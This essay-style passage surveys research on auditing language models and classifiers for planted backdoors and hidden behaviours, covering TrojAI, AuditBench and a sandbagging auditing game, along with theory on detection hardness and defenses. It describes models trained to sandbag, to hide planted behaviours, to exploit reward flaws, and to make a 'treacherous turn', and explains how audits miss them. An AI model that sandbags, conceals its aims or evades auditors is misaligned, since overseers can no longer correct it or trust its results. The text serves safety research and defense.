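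## What have audits of trained models found?

Researchers have tested auditors on trained models in which they first hid a property, because they need to know the right answer to score the auditors. Some auditors have scored perfectly, and others have done worse than chance. The results depend heavily on how the researchers made the models, which limits what we can conclude from them about networks trained in the ordinary way.

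### Making models with a known secret

The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its final results. In each round, a test team trained a set of models for one task, such as recognising street signs, and planted trojans, the programme's word for backdoors, in about half of them. The trigger might be a small patch in an image or a certain phrase in a text. Competing teams wrote detectors, programs that receive a complete model and output the probability that it contains a trojan. They could practise on some of the models. The test team then ran the detectors, without human help, on models that no competitor had seen.

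For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours instead of triggers. They fine-tuned (further trained) copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is flattering users, another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is inventing citations about AI safety. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents describing a model that behaves that way. Each copy then went through a weaker or stronger form of secrecy training, which taught it not to admit the behaviour when asked. Combining the 14 behaviours with two teaching methods and two forms of secrecy training gave 56 models.

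The auditor in AuditBench was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under audit and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools and ran 16 audits of each model with each set. Over the resulting 11,648 audits, the auditor wrote about 290 million tokens.

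The UK AI Security Institute and its partners used human auditors to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model could hide a dangerous ability this way. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five language models. Two underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a secret cue. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching between languages while reasoning.

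A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. It had the weights of all five models and could compare them with a weaker model it knew was harmless. The team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when it could train them.

Anthropic organised an earlier game in 2025, in which four teams looked for the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four found it. All the teams examined the same model, so the result gives little idea of how often such audits succeed across models.

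### How often the auditors succeeded

TrojAI's main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random trojaned model than to a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a detector that always scores trojaned models higher has an AUC of 1. The TrojAI results in this table come from three teams that used trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model give a particular answer. The table counts only the best score from each of the 17 rounds that Reese and colleagues list for these teams.

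| Audit | Access | Success | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Complete model | AUC of 0.86 to 1.00 in 16 rounds, 0.71 in one | No single rate | At most 10 minutes per model in one round |
| AuditBench, chat only | Queries | 35.5% of audits | Not measured | 25,000 tokens per audit |
| AuditBench, best tool | Queries | 58.0% of audits | Not measured | 25,000 tokens per audit, plus the tool's own use |
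| Sandbagging game, first phase | Weights, no training | 1 of 2 sandbagging models | 3 of 3 harmless models | 160 person-hours |
| Sandbagging game, second phase | Weights and training | 1 of 2 sandbagging models | 2 of 3 harmless models | 80 more person-hours |

The 10-minute limit applied to a round on object detection, where the model finds and labels objects in a picture. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model because they tried too many combinations of objects, labels and positions. A team from Purdue University built a scanner that cut this to a few hundred seconds by testing the most suspicious combinations first, and the scanner still had an AUC of about 0.95.

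TrojAI's perfect scores on language models are the most striking, because the number of possible triggers is enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Purdue's detector, BAIT, searches for the model's response instead of the trigger. The trojaned models had been trained to respond to their triggers with a fixed sentence, which also made each word of the sentence a strong cue for the next. Once the first word appears, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each of the 32,000 tokens as a first word after some ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model confidently continues with the same sequence every time.

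BAIT detects tampering without finding the trigger. It also relies on the trojan making the model produce a fixed sentence, so it would have no sentence to find if a trojan made a model write subtly unsafe code in different words each time. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem despite the perfect scores, partly because an attacker could use an abstract concept as a trigger instead of a phrase.

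### False alarms

An AUC does not measure how many clean models a detector would flag, because that depends on how high a score counts as suspicious. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a persistent challenge. The main cause is what they call natural trojans, weaknesses that clean models pick up from their data. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may use grass to identify cows. Trigger inversion can find such a weakness and misclassify it as planted.

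Planted triggers and naturally occurring bad inputs can be hard to tell apart. In clean object-detection models, a search can find patches that change the model's answer more than half the time. In trojaned models, the search often recovers only a rough copy of the real trigger, and that copy works 50% to 70% of the time. Flagging one of these clean models as tampered with is a mistake, though the patch is still a real bad input. One TrojAI team reduced the problem by checking whether a suspected trigger only exploits the normal differences between two classes, such as the features that distinguish one kind of street sign from another. This improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

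In the sandbagging game, the blue team's false alarms were worse than its misses. After the first phase, it put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three harmless models. One of these was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to which the red team had added layers that did nothing, to make it look like a larger model with disappointing scores. The blue team also said it was confident that only one of the five models was fit to deploy, and that model was sandbagging. Under the game's rules, the team classified only one of the five models correctly.

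In the second phase, the blue team caught the sandbagging model it had missed and cleared one harmless model. But it lowered its estimate for the other sandbagging model from 93% to 49%, too low to count as a detection. It finished with two correct answers out of five. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

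AuditBench can't provide a false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. Its scoring also doesn't penalize an auditor for making nine wrong guesses along with a right one. If a model might have no hidden behaviour, a client who received ten guesses would need to know which, if any, were correct.

### When the hidden property is rare

A good score on a balanced test can still mislead if few real-world models have the property. Suppose a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones, and outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged". Its AUC is 0.90, close to the best results in TrojAI's early image rounds. The table shows the results of scanning 10,000 models with it.

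| | Half are trojaned | 1 in 1,000 is trojaned |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models | 5,000 | 10 |
| Trojaned and flagged | 4,500 | 9 |
| Clean and flagged | 500 | 999 |
| Share of flagged models that are trojaned | 90% | 0.9% |

In both columns, the detector classifies 90% of models correctly and has a distinguishing advantage of 0.8. But when trojans are rare, more than 99% of the models it flags have no trojan. Someone would have to investigate 1,008 flagged models to find 9 trojans.

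For half of the accusations to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about 9 of the 9,990 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. Researchers would need to test a detector on more than 3,000 clean models to show that it is this reliable. If it makes no false alarms on n clean models, they can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Purdue's object-detection team tested its method on 304 clean models, so even no false alarms would have shown only that the rate was below about 1%.

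A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Two independent detectors with these error rates would both flag about 8 of the 10 trojaned models and 100 of the clean ones, so about 7.5% of the models flagged by both would be trojaned. In practice, both might react to the same natural weakness in a clean model, in which case the second would help much less.

The calculation matters most to an auditor who screens thousands of public models. A client with strong reasons to suspect a particular trainer starts from a much higher probability than 1 in 1,000, so the client can take a flag from the same detector far more seriously.

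### When the recipe changes

AuditBench most clearly measures how much an auditor's success depends on how the models were trained. It varied the training but kept the behaviours, the original model and the auditor the same. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training.

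The best tool's success depends on one training recipe in particular, in which models learn a behaviour by predicting documents about it. With this tool, a helper model writes the beginnings of many texts, and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside any conversation. For document-trained models, this is close to what they saw in training. The tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of these models with the weaker secrecy training and 82.6% with the stronger. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than plain chat.

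TrojAI's detectors had similar trouble. The test team ran detectors written for one of three rounds of image classifiers on models from the other two. Some that did well in their own round did poorly elsewhere, although one group's detectors became more general over time. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training details that an outside auditor may not know, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

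Detector performance dropped most sharply on language models whose trojans were less reliable. The official test included a trojaned model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and detectors from four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 on it. The test team then tried these detectors on 12 models it had excluded because their triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times might accept one that works only occasionally.

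Changing the recipe does not always have this effect. In a question-answering round, the test team made the same comparison with models whose trojans worked far less often than those in the official test, and the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. The language-model result also comes from twelve models, too few to measure an AUC precisely, so it is better evidence that a perfect score can collapse than of how often it would.

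The timing of a trojan's response can affect detection even when the auditor already knows the trigger. The TrojAI test team trained probes on models' internal activations to recognise when a known trojan was active. The probes' average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response had always followed the trigger immediately in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text.

The sandbagging models also became harder to catch when the red team changed its method. In the practice game, the blue team read transcripts and tried different prompts, which mostly worked, although it missed one sandbagging model. For the final game, the red team trained its sandbagging models to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. This made their deliberate mistakes look genuine, and the same techniques were no longer reliable.

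### Why auditors missed things

A low success rate would be evidence of computational hardness only if no efficient auditor could do better, and in several of these studies a better one was easy to find. The text-continuation tool in AuditBench also came in a basic version, which had the same access to the same models but left the auditor to write the beginnings that the full version supplied. The auditor never used the basic version in two thirds of the audits that offered it. The auditor with the basic version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours of document-trained models that the full version reliably exposed.

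Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but didn't understand it. When one model can't solve a programming task, it cheats by writing code that only passes the given tests. A tool that reads internal activations reported features related to competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more excited as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the auditor attributed it to a desire to please the user.

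Extra access made some audits worse. The auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% with plain chat to 22.3% with a tool that altered the model's activations and was meant to make it more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions, and the auditor wasted effort following them up. In theory, extra access can't hurt the best possible auditor, because that auditor can ignore anything it doesn't need.

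The blue team's most effective technique in the sandbagging game was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and see whether its score jumped. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but the team ran out of time and never tried it on the one test where the second model was deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught that model if it had, and would also have cleared the harmless model with the useless layers. Some false alarms would have been hard to avoid, because the training also raised the scores of harmless models on certain tests.

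Successful audits are more informative about average-case difficulty. If an efficient auditor reliably detects models made with a certain recipe, that recipe does not produce models that are hard for every efficient auditor, at least at the sizes tested. BAIT's perfect score is evidence of this for trojans with fixed responses in models of about 7 billion parameters. It is not evidence about the cryptographic backdoors, which TrojAI did not test and which Reese and colleagues leave to future research.

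### Behaviour that nobody planted

Models with planted behaviours may be easier to audit than models that develop similar behaviour on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, while a behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out. TrojAI's test team found that fine-tuning many models from the same original model made trojans significantly easier to detect, because a detector could examine what had changed. TrojAI made all of its large language models this way because training each one from scratch would have cost too much.

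The red team trained its models to sandbag directly, so the models could do it without reasoning about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or might be harder to catch because it could adapt to the auditor's methods.

Either possibility is difficult to test, because researchers would need models that had developed a hidden behaviour unprompted, and would need to know what that behaviour was. TrojAI's test team tried to produce such models by training simple game-playing agents with rewards that favoured a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while somebody can stop it and misbehaves afterwards. None of the agents learned to do this, although the team could easily plant the same behaviour by tampering with the training data.

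AuditBench's models probably contain some problems that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama 3.3 already had, and they warn that an auditor may report one of these instead of the planted behaviour. Such a report would count as a wrong guess even if it were true. Nobody has a complete list of the original model's quirks, so nobody can calculate what share of them the auditors found.

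## When does an impossibility result need hardness over trained models?

Whether an impossibility result needs hardness over trained models depends on how the model was chosen. If an untrusted supplier chose it, a theorem about a single distribution of planted models is enough, as long as those models look like honestly trained ones. If an honest developer trained it and the concern is an accidental flaw, the theorem has to cover the distribution of models that honest training produces, and nobody has proved such a theorem for ordinary trained networks. A developer who keeps or rewards models that pass an audit creates a third distribution, and people disagree about whether to treat this case like a hostile supplier or an accidental flaw.

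### When a supplier chooses the model

A dishonest supplier needs only one kind of model that auditors cannot recognise, and can deliver it every time, however rarely ordinary training would produce it. The planted-model claim therefore describes a real limit for a client who receives weights from a stranger. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor.

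But the planted models have to resemble models the client would accept. Most of the white-box theorems compare them with networks whose first layer is random, or with obfuscated networks. A client who ordered an ordinary image classifier could immediately reject either kind. Worst-case theorems have the same weakness. Under standard assumptions, Wurm's theorem about backdoor patches implies that every efficient auditor misjudges some network, and a supplier who knew the auditor's method might deliver that network. But the hard networks in the proof encode logical formulas, and most clients could tell one from a trained classifier.

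Some attackers can poison only part of the training data, while an honest developer trains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues think this kind of poisoning probably can't produce undetectable backdoors, because existing statistical tests detect its traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes a similar position in its title. A hardness theorem about poisoning would have to describe the model that training produces from the poisoned data, so it would be hard to prove for most of the same reasons as a theorem about honest training.

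### When an honest developer trained it

Suppose a hospital trains its own model to decide which patients to see first, with no hostile party involved. The hospital wants to know whether some plausible patient record would get an absurd answer. A theorem about planted models does not show that this is hard to find out, because the hospital's model did not come from the planted distribution.

*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* points out that ordinary training could, by coincidence, produce any backdoor that somebody could insert by fine-tuning, so the only real difference between them is intention. That is a fair point about what is possible, but average-case hardness depends on how often each backdoor occurs. If ordinary training produces a hidden trigger once in 10³⁰ runs, the hospital can ignore the risk of it arising by accident, but a hostile supplier could insert it in every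 model.

### When passing the audit is rewarded

Developers rarely release the first model they train. They may test several and discard those that fail, or use the test during training to make the model more likely to pass.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues that these two uses of a detector have very different effects. In its example, a developer's training ideas 90% of the time produce misaligned models, meaning models with aims the developer would reject. The developer has a test that is about 90% accurate. Out of 1,000 models, about 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, along with about 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. Discarding the models that fail raises the chance that a remaining model is aligned from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead rewards passing during training, models of both kinds may learn to pass, and the chance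 could stay at 10%.

The same post compares this with looking for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a French phrase will find one, but putting up a poster that offers £1,000,000 to the first person who can ask for it in French will also attract people who don't speak French, because they will look up the words. The post also concedes that filtering can achieve very little. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

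Filtering has a limit that makes it much less dangerous than a hostile supplier. If a share p of models passes, no kind of model can become more than 1/p times as common among those that remain:

Pr[N is of this kind | N passes] ≤ Pr[N is of this kind] / p

In the example, 18% of models pass, so keeping only those models can make any kind of model at most about 5.6 times as common. If honest training produced a cryptographically obfuscated network once in 10³⁰ runs, a developer who kept only one model in a million would still find such a network at most once in 10²⁴ kept models. The same bound applies to the errors of a second auditor that the developer has held in reserve. If that auditor is wrong about 0.1% of all trained models, it is wrong about at most 0.56% of the models that pass the first test. The first test can't catch any of the bad models that remain, because it has already passed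 them.

Training against the audit has no such limit. Each small adjustment can make the model more likely to pass, and many adjustments together may lead to models that the original procedure would practically never have produced. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that optimising against a detector is likely to leave misalignment that the detector can no longer find. On this view, training against the audit has a similar effect to a supplier designing the model with knowledge of the auditor's method.

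The comparison holds only for the audit that the developer trained against, but an impossibility theorem must cover every efficient auditor. The suppliers in the backdoor theorems rely on a secret that nobody else can efficiently find. There is no proof that training against one audit creates anything similar, so a different audit might still work. Formally, training with the audit included is another training algorithm with its own honest distribution, which a theorem would have to cover.

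Developers can't completely separate training from testing. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* observes that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment. It argues that it is better to train on some of these signals and keep others for testing, because the choice affects how well developers can measure alignment afterwards.

Two models can also pass an audit for different reasons. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a system that predicts what sensors will show. A plan might produce good readings because it works or because someone tampers with the sensors, and selecting for good readings allows both. ARC hopes to tell the two apart by how the model arrives at its prediction. To rule out this approach, a theorem would have to show that no efficient auditor can distinguish the mechanisms in the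 models that training produces.

### Stating the claim precisely

A formal claim about trained models begins with a training algorithm Tₙ for each size n. Given a random seed r, the algorithm produces a network N = Tₙ(r). The claim also needs a yes-or-no question q about the network's behaviour, and a list of what the auditor A receives. A first attempt says that, for some fixed δ > 0, every efficient A satisfies

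Pr[A(N) = q(N)] ≤ 1 − δ

for all large n, where the probability is over the seed and the auditor's random choices.

This version fails for rare properties. If one model in 10,000 has the property, an auditor that always answers "no" is right 99.99% of the time. The claim is then false for any δ above 0.0001, however hard the property is to detect. A better measure gives equal weight to the models with the property and the models without it:

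S(A) = ½ Pr[A(N) = "yes" | q(N) = "yes"] + ½ Pr[A(N) = "no" | q(N) = "no"]

The auditor that always answers "no" now scores ½·0 + ½·1 = 0.5, the same as guessing. An auditor that catches 90% of the models with the property and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.9. The claim becomes S(A) ≤ ½ + ε for every efficient auditor A and all large n. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* includes the same condition in its definition of average-case detection, which compares trained models that have a backdoor with trained models that don't.

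This score equals ½ plus half the difference between the rates at which the auditor flags the two groups. That difference is the distinguishing advantage, with naturally flawed models in place of planted ones.

The property still has to occur with probability at least 1/n², or some other inverse power of n. Otherwise the theorem could be about models that nobody will ever train. Undetectable backdoors require a negligible ε because an auditor who suspects a trainer can pool weak evidence from many of that trainer's models. For accidental flaws, ε can be larger because verdicts on networks from other seeds don't settle whether one particular network is flawed. A theorem with ε = 0.1 would limit every efficient auditor to a balanced score of 60%, which would be a serious obstacle.

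The scope of an impossibility result also depends on what the auditor receives. A theorem about auditors who see only the weights would not rule out a successful auditor who also has the random seed and the training data, both of which ARC's "train and explain" proposal would use.

Such a claim could be about the small transformers that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained to check sums. The size n would be the length of the numbers, and the auditor would have to decide whether a model ever makes a mistake. An auditor that always answered "no" would be correct for 99.3% of the 8-bit models and 70.7% of the 12-bit ones, but its balanced score would be 50% for both. Testing every input takes time exponential in n, and nobody has shown whether an auditor who reads the weights could be much faster.

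### Why a proof is difficult

The most obvious problem is specifying the distribution of trained weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that pre-trained models have no standard distribution of clean weights and that nobody has a formula for one, so it defines its own. It claims that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient auditor can distinguish its backdoored versions of pre-trained image classifiers from models drawn from that distribution. Because this claim is about planted models, it does not establish how hard it is to find flaws that training produces by itself.

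A proof would not need a formula if there were a way to build a hard problem into a network without changing the network's distribution. When one layer stays random throughout training, that layer can be the hard problem, as in the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues. When training changes every weight, the problem must be built in before training starts, and nobody knows how to ensure that it still corresponds to a question about the trained network's behaviour.

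Most real models also don't belong to a natural family of growing size, and terms like "efficient" and "negligible" are only defined for an infinite sequence of models. A company trains a language model of one size on one collection of text, and no agreed rule defines a version a million times larger. Someone would have to decide how the depth, training time and data should grow, and different decisions would lead to different theorems. The seed has to grow too, because a 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion different networks of each size, and an auditor could in principle store the answers for all of them.

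Cryptographers also have to choose a key size, which they do by estimating how many steps the best known attack would take. Those estimates come from decades of attacks on a few standard problems. No audit question about trained networks has a comparable history of attacks.

Auditors also often have only one model to audit. A hardness theorem would be about the average over all possible training seeds, but the developer of a very large model may use only one. Like a single backdoored network, the resulting network can be hard to audit only in the sense that it came from a distribution of networks that are hard to audit on average. Researchers can't test whether the distribution is hard without repeating the training many times, which they can afford only for small models.

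The last obstacle is that no known reduction shows that detecting accidental flaws in ordinary trained networks is as hard as an established hard problem. The white-box backdoor theorems mostly rely on the hardness of telling a structured distribution from an unstructured one, where unstructured instances almost never contain the structure by chance. These assumptions suit comparisons between models with planted backdoors and honestly trained models. An impossibility result for accidental flaws would require that honest training produce both flawed and flawless models reasonably often, and that no efficient auditor can tell them apart.

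Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are both common among random 3SAT formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable. But nobody knows how to turn such a formula into a network that looks as if ordinary training produced it. The collision theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues avoids this problem because it concerns the search question instead.

### Taking control of the randomness

A client can sometimes make the planted-model theorems irrelevant by verifying the training run. In the random Fourier feature theorem, the dishonest trainer uses the right algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest verifiable computation, a technique that lets a trainer prove it ran a given algorithm correctly and lets the client check the proof efficiently.

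The proof must cover the random numbers as well, since revealing them is not enough. Goldwasser and colleagues list three solutions:

- the client supplies the random numbers;
- the trainer proves that it sampled them correctly;
- several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

The third solution uses a coin-flipping protocol, which is easiest to explain with two parties. The trainer picks a string of bits, say 0110, and sends it in a sealed form that the client can't read and the trainer can't change. The client replies with its own string, say 1011. The trainer then unseals its string, and they combine the two by writing 1 wherever the bits differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. If either party chose its string at random, the result is random too.

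If a client has verified both the algorithm and the random numbers, the client's model comes from the honest distribution. The supplier's planted distribution no longer matters, although the model may still have accidental flaws.

The trainer has to do considerably more work to produce such a proof than to train the model. More seriously, the method only helps a client who specifies the training procedure and is paying for computing power. Many clients also pay for expertise, so the supplier chooses the data, the architecture and the settings. A dishonest supplier could hide the problem in one of those choices, and a proof that it followed its own procedure would not help. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case to future work.

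*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) studies a different check, in which the client outsources the same training more than once. Comparing the results can expose a dishonest trainer only if the trainers don't all collude.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client might try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, by training the delivered model further. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can prevent this. For every network, there is another that computes exactly the same function but whose weights never change under gradient descent, whatever the training objective. This second network has one more layer and is larger by only a constant factor. A client who tried further training would, however, notice that the weights were not changing.

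In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed a remedy that works even if the backdoor is undetectable. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The method uses random self-reduction, the technique behind the discrete logarithm example, but here it helps the defender.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some n. If somebody has sabotaged the program for n = 100 so that it gives the wrong answer to 8 + 6, the user can still get the right one. The user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 8 + 57, which is 65, and 6 − 57, which is 49 modulo 100. The user then asks for 65 + 49 and gets 14, without ever entering 8 + 6. If the program also makes errors at random on 15% of inputs, the user can repeat this with new random numbers and take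 the most common answer.

This works because the correct answers follow a pattern that links each input to many others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore make assumptions about the correct answers, which the supplier doesn't control. Their only assumption about the supplied model is that it is accurate on average, which the client can check with labelled examples.

For numerical predictions, they assume that the correct answers are close to a linear function and that inputs are spread uniformly over a known convex region. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the client picks two random points on a line through it, queries the model at both, and extrapolates the answers back to the suspicious input. Suppose the points are on the same side of the suspicious input, at distances 0.90 and 0.95 from it, and the model's answers are 6.80 and 6.90. The answers rise by 2 per unit of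 distance, so the prediction is 6.80 − 0.90 × 2 = 5.00. The client never queries the model at the suspicious input, so whatever output the supplier arranged there doesn't affect the prediction.

The two points depend on each other, but each by itself is uniformly distributed over the region. A model that is accurate on nearly all inputs is therefore very likely to be accurate at both. The client repeats the process and takes the median, in case a few of the points have wrong answers. Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's outputs near the input, lacks this protection because a supplier can corrupt the entire neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably affecting the model's overall accuracy.

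The method magnifies small errors. If the two answers had been 6.81 and 6.89, each wrong by 0.01, the prediction would have been 5.37. This gets worse with more inputs, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its edge. In a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, half the volume is within 0.0007 of the surface. Two random points on the same line from the centre are therefore usually very close together, so a tiny error in either answer greatly changes the slope.

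Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line. They also give a version for the linear case that magnifies errors less, provided any noise in the correct answers is harmless. It uses labelled examples to estimate and remove the bias that a supplier could introduce.

For yes-or-no classifiers, they use a different method that produces a whole clean model. Write each input as +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

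½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is Fourier-heavy if none of the nonzero weights on the products in its Fourier expansion is very small. If a supplier changes the answer on one input in a million, each weight changes by at most two millionths, so the large weights remain large. The client queries the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the products with large weights, then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from fresh labelled data. The list of products is almost certainly the same whatever backdoor the supplier chose, so the new model contains practically no trace of that choice.

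Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. When about log n of the n inputs are relevant, this method takes polynomial time. A standard way to learn such a function from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 inputs, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

Some of these guarantees hold only if the supplied model is extremely accurate. The figures below are for 1,000 inputs, and the polynomial figure omits constants.

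| Correct answers are close to | Error allowed in the supplied model | Labelled examples for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A decision tree of depth 3 | Wrong on about 1 input in 2,300 | Yes |
| A yes-or-no function of 10 inputs | Wrong on about 1 input in 38 million | Yes |
| A linear function | 1/20,000 of the final error, on most inputs | None |
| A polynomial of degree 3 | About 1/10¹² of the final error, on most inputs | None |

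A client would need more than 100 million labelled examples to confirm the accuracy in the second row. The results also assume uniformly distributed inputs, so they don't cover photographs or sentences. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help with real models.

Their setting reverses the game of Christiano and colleagues, in which the trigger is random and the attacker chooses the rest. Here, the attacker may choose the input but not the correct answers or the distribution. The client is guaranteed an answer that the supplier could barely influence and that is accurate on average, but it may still be wrong for the particular input.

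No method of this kind can work for every task while remaining faster than training a new model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. He showed that querying the correct function saves essentially no time over learning from random examples if the learner must handle every possible distribution of inputs. A client who queries a supplied model can't do better than such a learner, even if the supplier is perfectly honest. The extreme case is a task whose correct answers have no pattern. Each query then reveals the answer for only one input, so the client might as well collect labelled examples and ignore the supplier's model.
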